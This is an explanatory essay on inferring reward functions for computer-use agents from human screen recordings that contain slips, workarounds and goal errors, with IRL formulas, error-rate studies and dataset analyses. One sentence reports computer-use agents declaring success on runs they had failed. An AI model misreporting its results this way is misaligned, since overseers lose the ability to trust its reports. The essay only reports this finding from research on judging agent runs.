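# Learning rewards for computer-use agents from flawed human demonstrations

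## What does it mean to learn a reward from recordings of computer use?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in ordinary software by reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes and sometimes commands. Developers train many of these agents on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing a task on a computer. The most direct method trains the agent to do what the person did. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), studied since the late 1990s, is instead a way to estimate what the person was trying to achieve. It produces a reward function, which assigns scores to states or actions to represent what is worth achieving, regardless of how the agent gets there.

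Recordings of people at work include their mistakes. Suppose a recorder runs while a clerk files travel claims in her employer's expenses system. She clicks "Delete claim" instead of "Attach receipt" and has to undo it. This is a slip, an action the person did not intend. She also splits every claim above 500 euros to avoid a second approval. This is a workaround, a deliberate and repeated departure from the intended procedure to get past an obstacle. Finally, she charges a trip to a closed project code that she believes is open. This is a goal error, a well-executed action towards the wrong target because of a false belief or a bad plan. Psychologists' theories of human error make finer distinctions, but the recording doesn't label even these three types, which all appear as ordinary clicks and keystrokes.

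### From the screen to a trajectory

A recorder stores several streams of data at once. The tool that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built for *OPENCUA* captures screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, a list of the on-screen controls that programs expose to screen readers and similar aids. The tree makes it possible to match a click's coordinates to a button named "Delete claim". *Work2Skill* (2026) notes, of its own recorder, that not every program supplies a usable tree.

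The raw log is dense and repetitive. *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints a sample from a recorder that films the screen at 30 frames a second. In it, one double-click on a file produces four mouse entries within about a quarter of a second, and a little later the same line for the Ctrl key repeats many times. The paper's parser condenses the log by merging consecutive keystrokes into stretches of text, joining press, movement and release into a single drag, and deleting the spurious single click that precedes a double-click. The recorder for *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) groups keystrokes within one second into one action. After such grouping, clicks make up 70.8% of that benchmark's 1,550 single-action samples.

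This kind of cleaning already removes some errors. Zhang and colleagues' parser applies each Backspace to reproduce the text the user finally entered. If the clerk types "Brusels" and corrects it, the cleaned log should contain only "Brussels", so the typo never reaches a learner. The click on "Delete claim" stays in the log because no comparable rule covers it.

Each action also needs a state, meaning the screen as it stood before the person acted. The obvious choice is the video frame at the moment of the click, but by then the pointer already rests on the button and gives the answer away. Wang and colleagues therefore go back to the point where the mouse began to move and take the last visually distinct frame before it. The finished demonstration is a trajectory:

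(I, ⟨s₀, a₀⟩, ⟨s₁, a₁⟩, …, ⟨s_T, a_T⟩)

Here I is a written instruction, each s is a screenshot, and each a is the action that followed. In the clerk's case, the instruction I might be "file the claim for the Brussels trip", s₃ might be a half-filled form, a₃ the click on "Delete claim", and a₄ the undo. The recording doesn't include her belief about the project code or her reason for splitting claims.

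### Imitating, inferring, judging

Imitation learning, also known as behavioural cloning or supervised fine-tuning, turns the trajectory into a prediction exercise. It trains a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its next action in each situation, to assign high probability to whatever the person did next. Writing π for the policy, training minimises

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | I, s₀, a₀, …, sₜ)

The formula has no term for whether a click was a good idea, so at the step where the clerk clicked "Delete claim" by mistake, this quantity still falls as the policy puts more probability on that click.

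IRL treats the same trajectory as evidence about a hidden quantity. In the version that Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) use in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and in the simple case where every action has a predictable result, the probability of a whole trajectory τ grows exponentially with the reward it collects:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ))

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The algorithm searches for the reward r under which the recorded trajectories are most probable, and reinforcement learning can then train a new policy to collect that reward. A reward for "claim filed, receipt attached" would explain most of what the clerk does. The algorithm must either treat the deletion and its undoing as noise or include some reward for them in r.

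A reward model is trained to score an agent's steps or finished runs. Like the output of IRL, it gives scores, but its training usually relies on verdicts about runs rather than on the assumption that the person in the recording chose well. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the job as deciding whether a run really fulfilled the instruction, given that instruction and the record of screens, actions and reasoning.

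The scoring can be quite fine-grained. For a mobile-phone agent, the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that acts as judge and supplies the numbers for this formula:

R(τ) = ½ · N_done / N_nec + ½ · N_nec / T

N_nec is the number of sub-goals the judge considers necessary, N_done is the number the run reached, and T is the number of steps. The judge also rates each action +1 if it is necessary, 0 if it is harmless but useless, and −1 if it pushes the task off course.

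Suppose the clerk's claim needs six sub-goals, one step each, and she takes eight steps because of the deletion and the undo. Her score is ½ + ½ · 6/8 = 0.875, where a clean run would get 1. The closed project code lowers her score only if the judge knows that the project has closed. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models on 1,019 runs with human verdicts and found that the models too readily accept runs in which the agent declares success but has failed. A goal error is the human equivalent of such a failure, so a judge may well overlook it too.

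### What carries over when the interface changes

The usual argument for learning a reward is that it transfers to new situations better than a policy does. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Ng and Russell (2000) with the idea that the reward is the most succinct and transferable description of a task. If the clerk's employer abolishes the second approval, a policy that copied her clicks may well go on splitting claims above 500 euros. An agent whose reward favors getting claims through and penalizes time spent on approvals would no longer gain anything by splitting them.

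Fu and colleagues tested the idea in a small maze. A moving point had to go around a wall to reach its goal, on the left during training and on the right at test time. The copied policy headed for the old passage, which was now blocked. A new policy, trained in the altered maze on a reward that depended only on the state, reached the goal consistently. In a harder task, they recovered a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, then disabled two of its legs. A policy retrained on the recovered reward scored 130.3, the copied policy scored −58.8, and a policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. The demonstrations in both tasks came from a well-trained artificial expert, so they contained no human errors.

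Restricting the reward to states was essential. When Fu and colleagues let it depend on actions as well, it failed in the altered maze much as the copied policy had, by favouring the old path. The cause is a known ambiguity. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, where Φ is any function of the state and s′ is the state that follows s, does not change which behaviour is best, so demonstrations cannot rule out such additions. In the expenses system, the learned reward might contain a bonus for clicking the third toolbar icon, because that click used to open the receipt dialogue and bring the claim nearer to completion. The bonus does no harm while the toolbar stays the same, but if a redesign makes the icon open something else, the reward will still include the bonus for clicking it.

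On real software, the better measurements are of policies rather than learned rewards. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) rebuilt an encyclopaedia, a news site and a shop in six versions from different eras of web design, keeping the tasks and content fixed. It trained a small language model by imitation on successful runs from version 1. The model completed 23.0% of the tasks on that version, 19.1%, 16.5% and 15.2% on the next three, and 9.7% on version 5, which resembles today's web. Without the imitation training, the same model completed 18.8% on version 5, so the training made it worse there. A teacher AI supplied the runs, so the fall comes from the change of interface and not from human mistakes. Smaller disturbances also reduce performance. *RealGUINoise* (2026) reports that interface noise cut the success rate of every desktop and web agent it tested, by 13.8% to 42.9% in relative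 terms.

But imitation can teach a model more than one fixed route. When Ishmam and Marino trained the model on versions 1 to 5 of the site together, it completed 29.7% of tasks on version 6, which was not used in training, compared with 23.0% without training. They also found an approach between copying routes and learning rewards. People refined a written plan for each task on one version of the site, and the teacher AI could then follow that plan on the other versions, where the recorded clicks would not have worked.

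They did not test an inferred reward, and the maze is an easier case than software. The maze's goal keeps the same coordinates when the wall moves, whereas a software redesign changes both what the agent observes and what each click does. A reward based on how the screen looks would fail after a redesign, just as the policy would. To keep working, the reward would have to depend on something like the claim's status in the expenses system.

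The theoretical results on transfer are also weaker than the slogan suggests. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that a reward can "in principle" transfer, but that demonstrations in one fixed environment identify it only in part. Demonstrations in two environments can be enough to identify it if the environments differ sufficiently in how actions lead to results. The clerk, for example, would have to be recorded on two quite different versions of the expenses system. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about how people choose, transfer cannot be guaranteed in general, even between nearly identical environments.

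These results mostly concern demonstrators who act optimally, or exactly as the learner's model assumes. Villin and colleagues extend theirs to suboptimal experts, with an additional error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. So a reward inferred from the clerk could transfer her false belief about the project code to the new interface, along with her competence.

### Where the recordings come from

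Paid annotators supply the tidiest demonstrations. Wang and colleagues recruited annotators through crowd-working platforms and annotation companies and collected 22,625 tasks, each with a written goal and averaging 18.6 steps. In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) estimate that the dataset took six months to collect and cost more than $32,000, or about $1.45 per task.

Their own alternative was online video. A YouTube tutorial shows the screen but has no log of clicks, so they trained a model on about 600,000 recorded web transitions to infer which action had turned one screen into the next. The model produced 53,125 trajectories from tutorials for 69 applications, at no annotation cost. For anyone studying human error, the drawback is that the model's errors look the same in the data as the person's mistakes.

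Recording tools for ordinary users collect more natural material. Zhang and colleagues offer one as a 170-megabyte application for Windows and macOS. They point out that such recordings have no annotations and no marked boundaries between tasks. The trajectory therefore lacks the instruction I, and a person or a program has to work out where one travel claim ends and an unrelated email begins. Sometimes a recording serves only the user who made it. *AppAgent-Claw* (2026) describes a system that replays a workflow after its user has demonstrated it once, though the paper disclaims robustness to arbitrary redesign.

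Recordings of employees' daily work are the source closest to the clerk's case. Workarounds and goal errors like hers should be more common there than in annotators' recordings, because an annotator with a set task has no second approver to avoid and no budget to charge wrongly. In April 2026, Meta told its US staff that it would start making such recordings under the name Model Capability Initiative. The software was to log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in selected work applications and websites, and take periodic screenshots for context. An internal memo told employees they could help the models improve "simply by doing their daily work", according to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026). In LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026), a spokesperson said Meta wanted the recordings because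 agents that help people with everyday computer tasks need real examples of how people use computers, including how they navigate dropdown menus.

Staff could not opt out at first, and many objected. Some feared that the software would capture passwords and immigration documents, others that the data would help build their replacements. By early June a petition had more than 1,500 signatures, and Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, 2026). On 22 June the company halted the programme because sensitive data from it had been visible across the company (Washenko, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, 2026). Meta said it was investigating and had no indication that employees had accessed the data improperly (TechNews, *Meta 追蹤員工計畫驚傳內洩隱私資料，緊急關閉並展開調查*, 2026).

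The petition eventually passed 1,800 signatures. In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the programme was suspended but not cancelled, and that participation would be optional if it returned. Meta had not explained how it used the recordings or said whether it trained any model on them.

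## What errors do people make at a computer, and which end up in the recordings?

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined about 1,000 incidents in which people did something they had not meant to do. About 200 came from Norman's own collection and the rest from other researchers, accident reports and a study of pilots. Norman explained them with schemas, organised units of memory that each control a stretch of behaviour. An intention such as "drive home" activates a set of smaller schemas, and each one fires when the situation matches its conditions well enough. The match can be inexact, so the wrong schema sometimes fires. For example, a driver who means to stop at the fish shop, along a route that is mostly the route home, may miss the turning and drive straight home.

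In a capture error, a more familiar sequence of actions takes over from a similar one. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) describes someone who closes a document after an hour of editing and, when a box asks whether to close without saving, clicks Yes out of habit.

In a description error, the person specifies the intended action too loosely and acts on a similar object. One typist in Norman's collection wanted the tab key, a large bar at the top of the keyboard, and hit the space bar, a large bar at the bottom. The clerk's click on "Delete claim" could be a description error if the button looks like "Attach receipt", but the clerk could also have aimed badly, and the recording would look the same.

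A mode error comes from misjudging what state the system is in. Text editors around 1980 had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, typing "edit" in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and left no way to undo the damage. The clerk would make a mode error if she filed her own claim while the system was still set to her manager's account.

Norman excluded faulty goals and decisions from slips, but mode errors come close to that boundary. In a mode error, the person intends something sensible and carries it out properly, but misreads the situation. The clerk who believes the project code is open makes much the same kind of error, though about where the whole claim should go rather than what a control will do at that moment. Both errors produce fluent clicks that look deliberate, so a learner can't assume that slips always look clumsy.

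### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason used a broader scheme in *Human Error* (1990). It separates failures to carry out a plan from failures of the plan itself, and puts deliberate rule-breaking in its own category.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example at a computer | What the recording contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Attention fails and the action comes out wrong | Clicking "Delete claim" instead of "Attach receipt" | A wrong click, perhaps followed by an undo |
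| Lapse | Memory fails and a step drops out | Sending an e-mail without the promised attachment | Nothing at the point where the step belonged |
| Mistake | The action follows the plan, but the plan is wrong | Charging a trip to a closed project code | A fluent run to the wrong result |
| Violation | The person knowingly departs from a rule | Splitting a claim to avoid a second approval | A fluent run by a forbidden route |

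Many of Reason's lapses would count as slips in Norman's scheme, because Norman's slips include forgotten intentions and skipped steps. Reason also divided mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones, building on the work of the engineer Jens Rasmussen. De Montfort University's *Types of Error* describes rule-based behaviour as recognising a situation and applying a stored rule to it, and knowledge-based behaviour as thinking a situation through to set goals and plan. The clerk makes a rule-based mistake if she charges the trip to the code she always uses for Brussels when that rule is out of date. If she misunderstands an unfamiliar tax form and works out the wrong entry, her mistake is knowledge-based.

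A goal error is a mistake in Reason's sense. Workarounds fit less neatly into his category of violations, because they need not break any rule. For example, someone who retypes figures by hand because the import function keeps failing has departed from the intended procedure but may not have broken a rule. Some people keep such habits after the obstacle has gone.

In a later chapter, *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason argues that the situation matters at least as much as the person's state of mind in triggering an error and shaping its form. Fatigue, noise and stress make errors more likely but are neither necessary nor sufficient. If that is right, recordings made in different situations should contain different errors, even if they show the same people.

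### The forgotten last step

One lapse regular enough to have its own name is the post-completion error, in which a person achieves the main goal and then omits a remaining step. For example, people who know the procedure well still leave their card in the cash machine once they have the money, or their original in the photocopier once they have the copies.

Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, traced the error to working memory, the limited store for what a person is keeping in mind. They built a computational model in which goals form a hierarchy and compete for space in that store. While the main goal is active, it helps keep the remaining steps in memory. Once the person achieves it, the last step loses this support, and other demands on memory can push it out. The model therefore predicts the error when memory is heavily loaded. In their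 experiment, participants did a task with an extra final step under different memory loads, and they made the error under the conditions the model predicted. This would explain why people make the error often, but not every time.

Interruptions also make post-completion errors more likely. Reprimands seem to do little to prevent these errors, and redesign works better. For example, customers can't leave their card in a cash machine that has them swipe it at the start.

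The same thing could happen in the expenses system. Suppose the clerk files a claim on her manager's behalf, sees the confirmation message, and turns to something else without switching back to her own account. An hour later she files her own claim under the manager's name, a mode error caused by the earlier lapse. Every click in the first recording is correct, but the recording ends one action early, so someone checking it click by click would find nothing to remove. Norman observed that omissions are generally harder to detect than wrong actions, both for the person who makes them and for an onlooker.

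### How often people misclick and mistype

Collections of incidents can't provide error rates, because they include only the slips that somebody noticed and nobody counts the actions that went right. To measure error rates, researchers have turned to simple actions that can be repeated thousands of times in a laboratory or online.

For pointing, the starting point is Fitts' law, which predicts how long a person needs to reach a target of width W at distance A:

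MT = a + b · log₂(A/W + 1)

The constants a and b depend on the person and the device. The law says nothing directly about misses, but Wobbrock, Cutrell and colleagues (2008), in *An Error Model for Pointing Based on Fitts’ Law*, showed that it implies a rate for them. Clicks scatter around the centre of a target in a bell curve, and by convention Fitts' law describes the speed at which about 4% of them land outside. If someone takes a time t instead, the law can be solved for the width at which that speed would still give 4% misses. Comparing this width with the real one gives the probability of a miss:

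P(miss) = 1 − erf(z/√2), where z = 2.066 · (W/A) · (2^((t − a)/b) − 1)

Here z is the distance from the centre of the target to its edge, in standard deviations of the scatter, and the standard function erf converts z into the share of clicks that land inside. For a 16-pixel icon 320 pixels away, using the average constants from the experiment's timed trials (a = −84 milliseconds, b = 225 milliseconds), Fitts' law predicts a movement of about 0.90 seconds, with 4% misses. If the person takes 0.72 seconds, a fifth less time, the predicted miss rate rises to about 25%.

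Wobbrock and colleagues tested the formula on 16 people and 28,800 clicks. They first measured each person's normal speed, then set a metronome to between 40% and 130% of the time that Fitts' law predicted for that person, and asked them to click on every beat. The predicted error rates were within 3.59 percentage points of the observed ones on average. Over all speeds, people missed 12.37% of the time on targets 64 pixels wide, 20.97% at 32 pixels and 30.99% at 16 pixels. Distance mattered much less, with the error rate rising from 19.59% at 192 pixels to 23.62% at 512, a difference that was not statistically significant. This departs from the formula, which uses only the ratio of size to distance.

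These rates are high because the metronome forced many people to hurry. When it ran at each person's predicted pace, the rate was 5.78%. Even the familiar figure of 4% partly reflects the instructions participants were given. In the untimed first phase, they saw their error rate after each block and were told to keep it at 4%, and their actual rate was 4.37%. A person at work has no such display, and can slow down before clicking a dangerous button.

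Still, small error rates add up over a task. If every click had an independent 4% chance of missing, a recording with 13 clicks would contain at least one miss about 41% of the time. Many of those misses would land on empty space and do nothing, but others would land on an adjacent button.

Typing has been studied on a much larger scale. For *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers on a typing-practice website to copy 15 English sentences as quickly and accurately as they could. Among the 168,960 people they analysed, the finished text contained 1.17% errors on average. Corrections were more common, with Backspace and Delete making up 6.3% of keypresses, or 2.29 per sentence. In a closer analysis of 783 typists, wrong letters (1.65%) were more common than missing letters (0.80%) or extra ones (0.67%).

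The fastest tenth of typists left errors in 0.71% of their text, compared with 1.78% for the slowest tenth. Speed appears to have the opposite effect in the other study, where a person who hurries towards a target misses it more often. The difference is presumably that people who usually type fast are more skilled than slow typists.

The volunteers had chosen to test their typing, most were young, and 72% had taken a typing course. Dhakal and colleagues also excluded anyone with an error rate above 25%. Office workers composing their own text between interruptions could have higher error rates. The device also matters. *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019) reports an uncorrected error rate of 2.3% among 37,370 volunteers typing on phones.

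A parser that applies each Backspace, such as the one in *ShowUI-Aloha*, removes corrected errors before training. The error rate in the training data would be closer to the 1.17% rate of uncorrected errors, and those errors look like text the person wanted.

### Which errors reach the training data

Dataset builders influence the errors in their recordings before any cleaning starts. For the web recordings in *MolmoWeb* (2026), workers received their tasks and detailed guidelines, and a warning message discouraged them from acting too quickly because the recording tool needed time to capture each screenshot. People who take longer over each movement should also miss less often, according to Wobbrock and colleagues' formula. The data company Snorkel AI then checked that the annotations were correct.

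For *OmniGUI* (2026), a benchmark for smartphone agents, ten people who had used Android daily for more than five years devised the scenarios and recorded themselves completing them. The benchmark uses their 709 recordings as "optimal ground-truth trajectories". Because the participants devised the tasks themselves, they were unlikely to misunderstand the goals.

Other projects keep more of what people actually do. *UI-Mate* (2026) collected human recordings of real workflows to capture natural habits and rare situations that automated runs miss. It checks whether the person completed the task and whether each action fits the visible change on the screen. It repairs damaged frames where possible, discards only recordings that are beyond repair, and leaves the details of the person's actions unchanged. A misclick that the person later corrected could pass both checks, since the click changed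 the screen and the person completed the task.

Wang and colleagues explicitly wanted errors in AgentNet, the dataset collected for *OpenCUA*, because an agent that never sees an error has little chance to learn how to detect one and recover. Earlier projects had required "gold" demonstrations in which every step was correct. Wang and colleagues dropped that requirement and kept annotators' errors, on the understanding that they could identify them.

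In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared seven existing training sets for computer-use agents and classed four as containing only perfect trajectories. AgentNet was the only one of the seven whose errors came from human demonstrators. They sampled 100 AgentNet trajectories and labelled the root causes of the errors. Execution errors made up 84.3%. Their category covers choosing the wrong control, missing the right one, and entering the wrong text or value, so it consists largely of slips.

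Agents fail differently from people. Hu and colleagues applied the same scheme to 619 failed runs by six AI agents, and execution errors were the root cause in only 19.1%. Planning and perception errors accounted for 57.3%. One agent, asked for a figure from the most recent tax return, opened the 2023 return although the 2024 return was also on the screen. On another task, it counted ten award categories as nine and ordered nine trophies. In the remaining 23.5% of runs, the agent ran out of steps or stopped before the task was done.

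Hu and colleagues say AgentNet's errors are mostly misclicks, typos and wrong menus because they come from "a human who knows the goal". That is plausible, but the annotation doesn't separate this cause from task difficulty, since the agents' tasks were also much harder. The agents' test trajectories averaged about 60 steps, and 68.4% involved several applications, compared with 18.8 steps and 7.2% in AgentNet. A longer task gives anyone more chances to plan badly or lose track.

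The figure of 84.3% is also an estimate, as Hu and colleagues say, and it is a share of the errors found, so it doesn't measure how often annotators erred. The boundary between categories isn't always clear either. When one agent created five events in the wrong calendar application, the main text lists this as a wrong decision, but the appendix lists it as an execution error, the choice of a wrong control.

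How soon an error becomes visible may matter more than any of this. AgentNet's error notes come from comparing the screen before and after each step, so they can include only errors that show immediately. Among the agents' failures, 78.1% became evident three or more steps after the root cause, with a median delay of 17 steps. Hu and colleagues could trace those failures because they knew the correct value at every stage of the agents' tasks. Someone labelling the clerk's recording would see the deleted claim immediately, but would accept the closed project code as correct unless they had a list of open projects.

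Slips are easier to find in human recordings because a person's slip is more likely than an agent's to come with a visible repair. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for labelling recordings at four levels: the raw input, what it does in the interface, the method it belongs to, and the goal. The labels matched manual ones in 77.3% to 87.3% of cases, depending on the type of label, in a check of 2,342 actions from three datasets, including AgentNet. On the same tasks, agents showed fewer corrections, requests for help and recoveries than people did.

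Their comparison of sighted and blind users shows that not every detour is an error. The two groups' raw actions differed sharply, but they largely used the same methods, and the blind users' extra effort lay mostly in navigation. For example, a screen-reader user may press Tab six times to reach a button that a sighted user clicks directly. A learner that marked those six keypresses as inefficient would be wrongly marking down competent work.

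### What selection does to the mixture

Keeping only successful recordings changes the mix of errors, even if people make every kind equally often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 recordings each contain one slip and another 100 each contain one goal error. People notice and repair 90 of the slips before they finish, but only 10 of the goal errors. The successful recordings then contain 90 slips and 10 goal errors, so slips rise from half of the errors to nine tenths, which is close to the share of execution errors in AgentNet.

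Paid annotation probably has the same effect at an earlier stage, since people given a set task have little chance to mistake the goal and little reason to use a workaround. Some habits will still appear in the recordings. Wang and colleagues' recorder ran on annotators' personal computers, where people presumably took their usual detours through menus.

The evidence for a selection effect is uneven. The collection procedures are documented, and the high share of execution errors in AgentNet has been measured, though only on a small sample. It is an inference that the share is high because annotators know the goal. It is also an inference that recordings of daily work, such as those Meta began to collect from its staff, contain more goal errors and workarounds, since Hu and colleagues labelled no such recordings.

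There isn't even a partial count of workarounds. All twelve of Hu and colleagues' error types describe ways a task goes wrong, but the clerk's split claims go through. To count her workaround, an annotator would have to know that the company requires a second approval above 500 euros and that she splits her claims to avoid it.

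## What does a reward learner conclude when the demonstrator errs?

An IRL algorithm needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's actions depend on what the person wants. The simplest is that people always choose the best action. Under that assumption, if the clerk clicks "Delete claim" by mistake, she must have wanted the claim deleted. The usual models therefore allow for noise.

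### The Boltzmann model

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls one such rule the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning. It gives the probability that a person in state s takes action a:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, is the immediate reward plus the discounted reward that follows if the person acts well from then on. For "Attach receipt" it includes the eventual reimbursement, and for "Delete claim" it includes the time lost in restoring the claim. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly differences in value affect the choice. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the best action approaches 1. If "Attach receipt" is worth 2 more than "Delete claim", the clerk clicks it 88% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β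 = 2. Under this model, mistakes that lose more value are rarer.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives one of several arguments for the exponential form. It starts from a person who settles for an option that is good enough, so her choices fall short of the best by some average amount. Many probability distributions over her choices have that average shortfall. The Boltzmann rule is the one with the highest entropy, so using it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the shortfall itself. β falls as the shortfall grows.

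Pitis requires that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depend only on the difference in their values, regardless of which other actions are available. When there are three or more actions and better actions are always more likely than worse ones, only the exponential rule satisfies this condition. Many other rules also satisfy it when there are only two actions. Pitis proposes the condition as a principle for designing agents, not as a finding about people.

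*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person who followed the rule exactly would also need perfect estimates of every Q. The clerk who thinks a closed project code is open doesn't have them.

### Maximum-entropy IRL, step by step

IRL has to reverse the Boltzmann rule, inferring values from behaviour instead of predicting behaviour from values. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the best-known method for doing this, with the aim of learning how taxi drivers choose their routes.

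The method first describes every path by a list of features f. For a taxi route these were the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. For the clerk they might be receipts attached, claims deleted and clicks made. The reward of a path is a weighted sum of its features, θ·f, and the algorithm has to find the weights θ.

It then averages the features over the demonstrations. If the clerk deletes three claims by mistake while filing 100, the average is 0.03 deletions per claim. The algorithm looks for a probability distribution over paths that has the same averages. If the reward is a weighted sum of those features, paths drawn from this distribution have the same average reward as the clerk's, whatever the true weights are.

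Many distributions have the right averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, because it adds no preference between paths that the averages don't require. The result is the exponential formula for trajectories that Fu and colleagues later used, here with θ·f as the reward:

P(path) = exp(θ·f) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) adds up exp(θ·f) over all possible paths, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Two paths with equal reward are therefore equally likely.

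To find θ, the algorithm raises the probability of the recorded paths a little at a time. The direction of each adjustment is simple to state:

gradient = (average features in the recordings) − (average features the current θ predicts)

Suppose the current weights predict 0.20 deletions per claim, but the recordings contain 0.03. The gradient for that feature is −0.17, so the algorithm lowers the weight on deletion and predicts again, repeating until the two averages match. If every action has a predictable result, the search can't get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the best solution.

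The predicted averages are the hardest part to compute, since the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every path by using a backward pass and a forward pass. The backward pass starts at the end of the task and computes, for each state, the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways of continuing from there. An action's probability is its share of that sum. This is the Boltzmann rule again, with the logarithm of the action's sum in place of βQ. The forward pass then uses these probabilities, starting from the first state, to compute how often each state should occur.

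The drivers' data came from 25 Pittsburgh taxis over 12 weeks. Ziebart and colleagues cut the recordings into about 13,000 trips, dropped roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, and trained on a fifth of the rest. They then tested the model on 7,403 other trips, giving it only the start and end of each. The model's most likely route shared 78.79% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.38% for the fastest route and 77.30% for a model that applied the Boltzmann rule separately at each junction.

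The junction-by-junction model did worse on these trips, and it has a known defect. If three equally good routes lead to the same place and two share their first stretch, it gives those two a probability of 25% each and the other route 50%, while the maximum-entropy model gives all three the same probability.

Because this method has to match the averages, a policy that follows the fitted probabilities will delete three claims in 100, as the clerk did. To stop deleting them, an agent has to maximise the learned reward instead of reproducing the fitted behaviour. The method also took the place where a taxi stopped as its destination, so it would have treated a driver who went to the wrong address as wanting to go there.

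### What the clerk's errors do to the estimate

With two options the whole calculation fits on one line. Dividing the Boltzmann probability of option A by that of option B and taking logarithms gives

Q(A) − Q(B) = (1/β) · ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of occasions on which the person chose A. The examples below set β = 1.

Suppose the clerk means to attach a receipt 100 times and hits "Delete claim" three times. The inferred reward gap is ln(97/3) = 3.48 in favour of attaching. With 10 misclicks the gap would be 2.20, and with 30 it would be 0.85. Random error shrinks the estimate towards zero but doesn't change its sign until she misclicks more than half the time.

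If the demonstrator never misclicked, the formula would give an infinite reward gap between the right click and the wrong one, so a few errors help the learner judge how strongly she prefers the right click. Villin and colleagues exclude from their analysis demonstrators who never choose a worse action, because they need randomness in the demonstrator's choices to identify the reward.

But the size of the estimated gap is only meaningful if errors become rarer as the stakes rise. If she misclicks 3% of the time regardless of the stakes, the estimate stays at 3.48 whether the neighbouring button deletes a draft or a year's accounts. Under the Boltzmann model, a true gap of 10 would produce about one misclick in 22,000.

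Researchers who measure perception have a similar problem when participants' attention wanders, so they fit a separate lapse rate. *Psychophysical measurements in children* gives the example of a 5% lapse rate, which limits accuracy to 97.5% even on the easiest trials. Fitting the lapse rate keeps these errors from distorting the other estimates, although nobody can tell from the data which individual answers were lapses.

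The clerk's workaround, by contrast, can give the estimate the wrong sign. She splits 95 of 100 claims above 500 euros, so the inferred gap is ln(95/5) = 2.94 in favour of splitting, nearly as large as her preference for attaching receipts. The learner would infer the same gap even if she would rather file claims whole and splits them out of habit. Ten times as many claims in the same proportions would leave the gap at 2.94 and cut its standard error from about 0.46 to 0.15, making the wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

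Psychologists who study choice often give habit its own term. The model in *Reinforcement Learning With Parsimonious Computation and a Forgetting Process* adds one bonus inside the exponential for repeating the previous choice and another for pressing the same key. *Catecholamine precursor modulation of human exploration* uses a longer history, with a habit strength for each option that rises when the person picks it and fades when they don't, regardless of the reward. If such a bonus contributed 4 to the clerk's choice, the value gap would be 2.94 − 4 = −1.06, against splitting. An experimenter can separate value from habit in a laboratory task because they set the payoffs, but the clerk's recording contains only the sum of the two.

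Slips are also partly systematic. The pointing experiments found that people miss small targets more often than large ones. Suppose two forms have the same "Attach receipt" button in different sizes, and the clerk misses the large one 1% of the time and the small one 10%. The inferred reward gaps are ln(99/1) = 4.60 for the large button and ln(90/10) = 2.20 for the small one. She wants the receipt attached just as much on both forms, but the learner infers that she wants it more on the form with the large button. An agent with time to complete only one of the forms would choose that one.

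This happens because the learner can infer only the product of β and the value gap from clicks. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function β(s) that can vary by state. If β on the form with the small button were 48% of β on the other form, the same value gap would explain both error rates. The clicks alone can't distinguish this explanation from a real difference in value, so the learner would need outside information, such as each button's width.

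Others have varied β by the source of the evidence. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses one set of rationality parameters for people's initial demonstrations and another for extra demonstrations that target particular features, because people attend to different things in the two. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β for comparisons of two AI outputs, giving a lower β to comparisons that are probably biased so that they count for less.

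The number of similar options causes another distortion. *LESS is More* (2020) describes a walker who can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. With one path on each side, the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of a half. With three similar paths on the right, the probability of going left drops to a quarter, even though the left path is unchanged.

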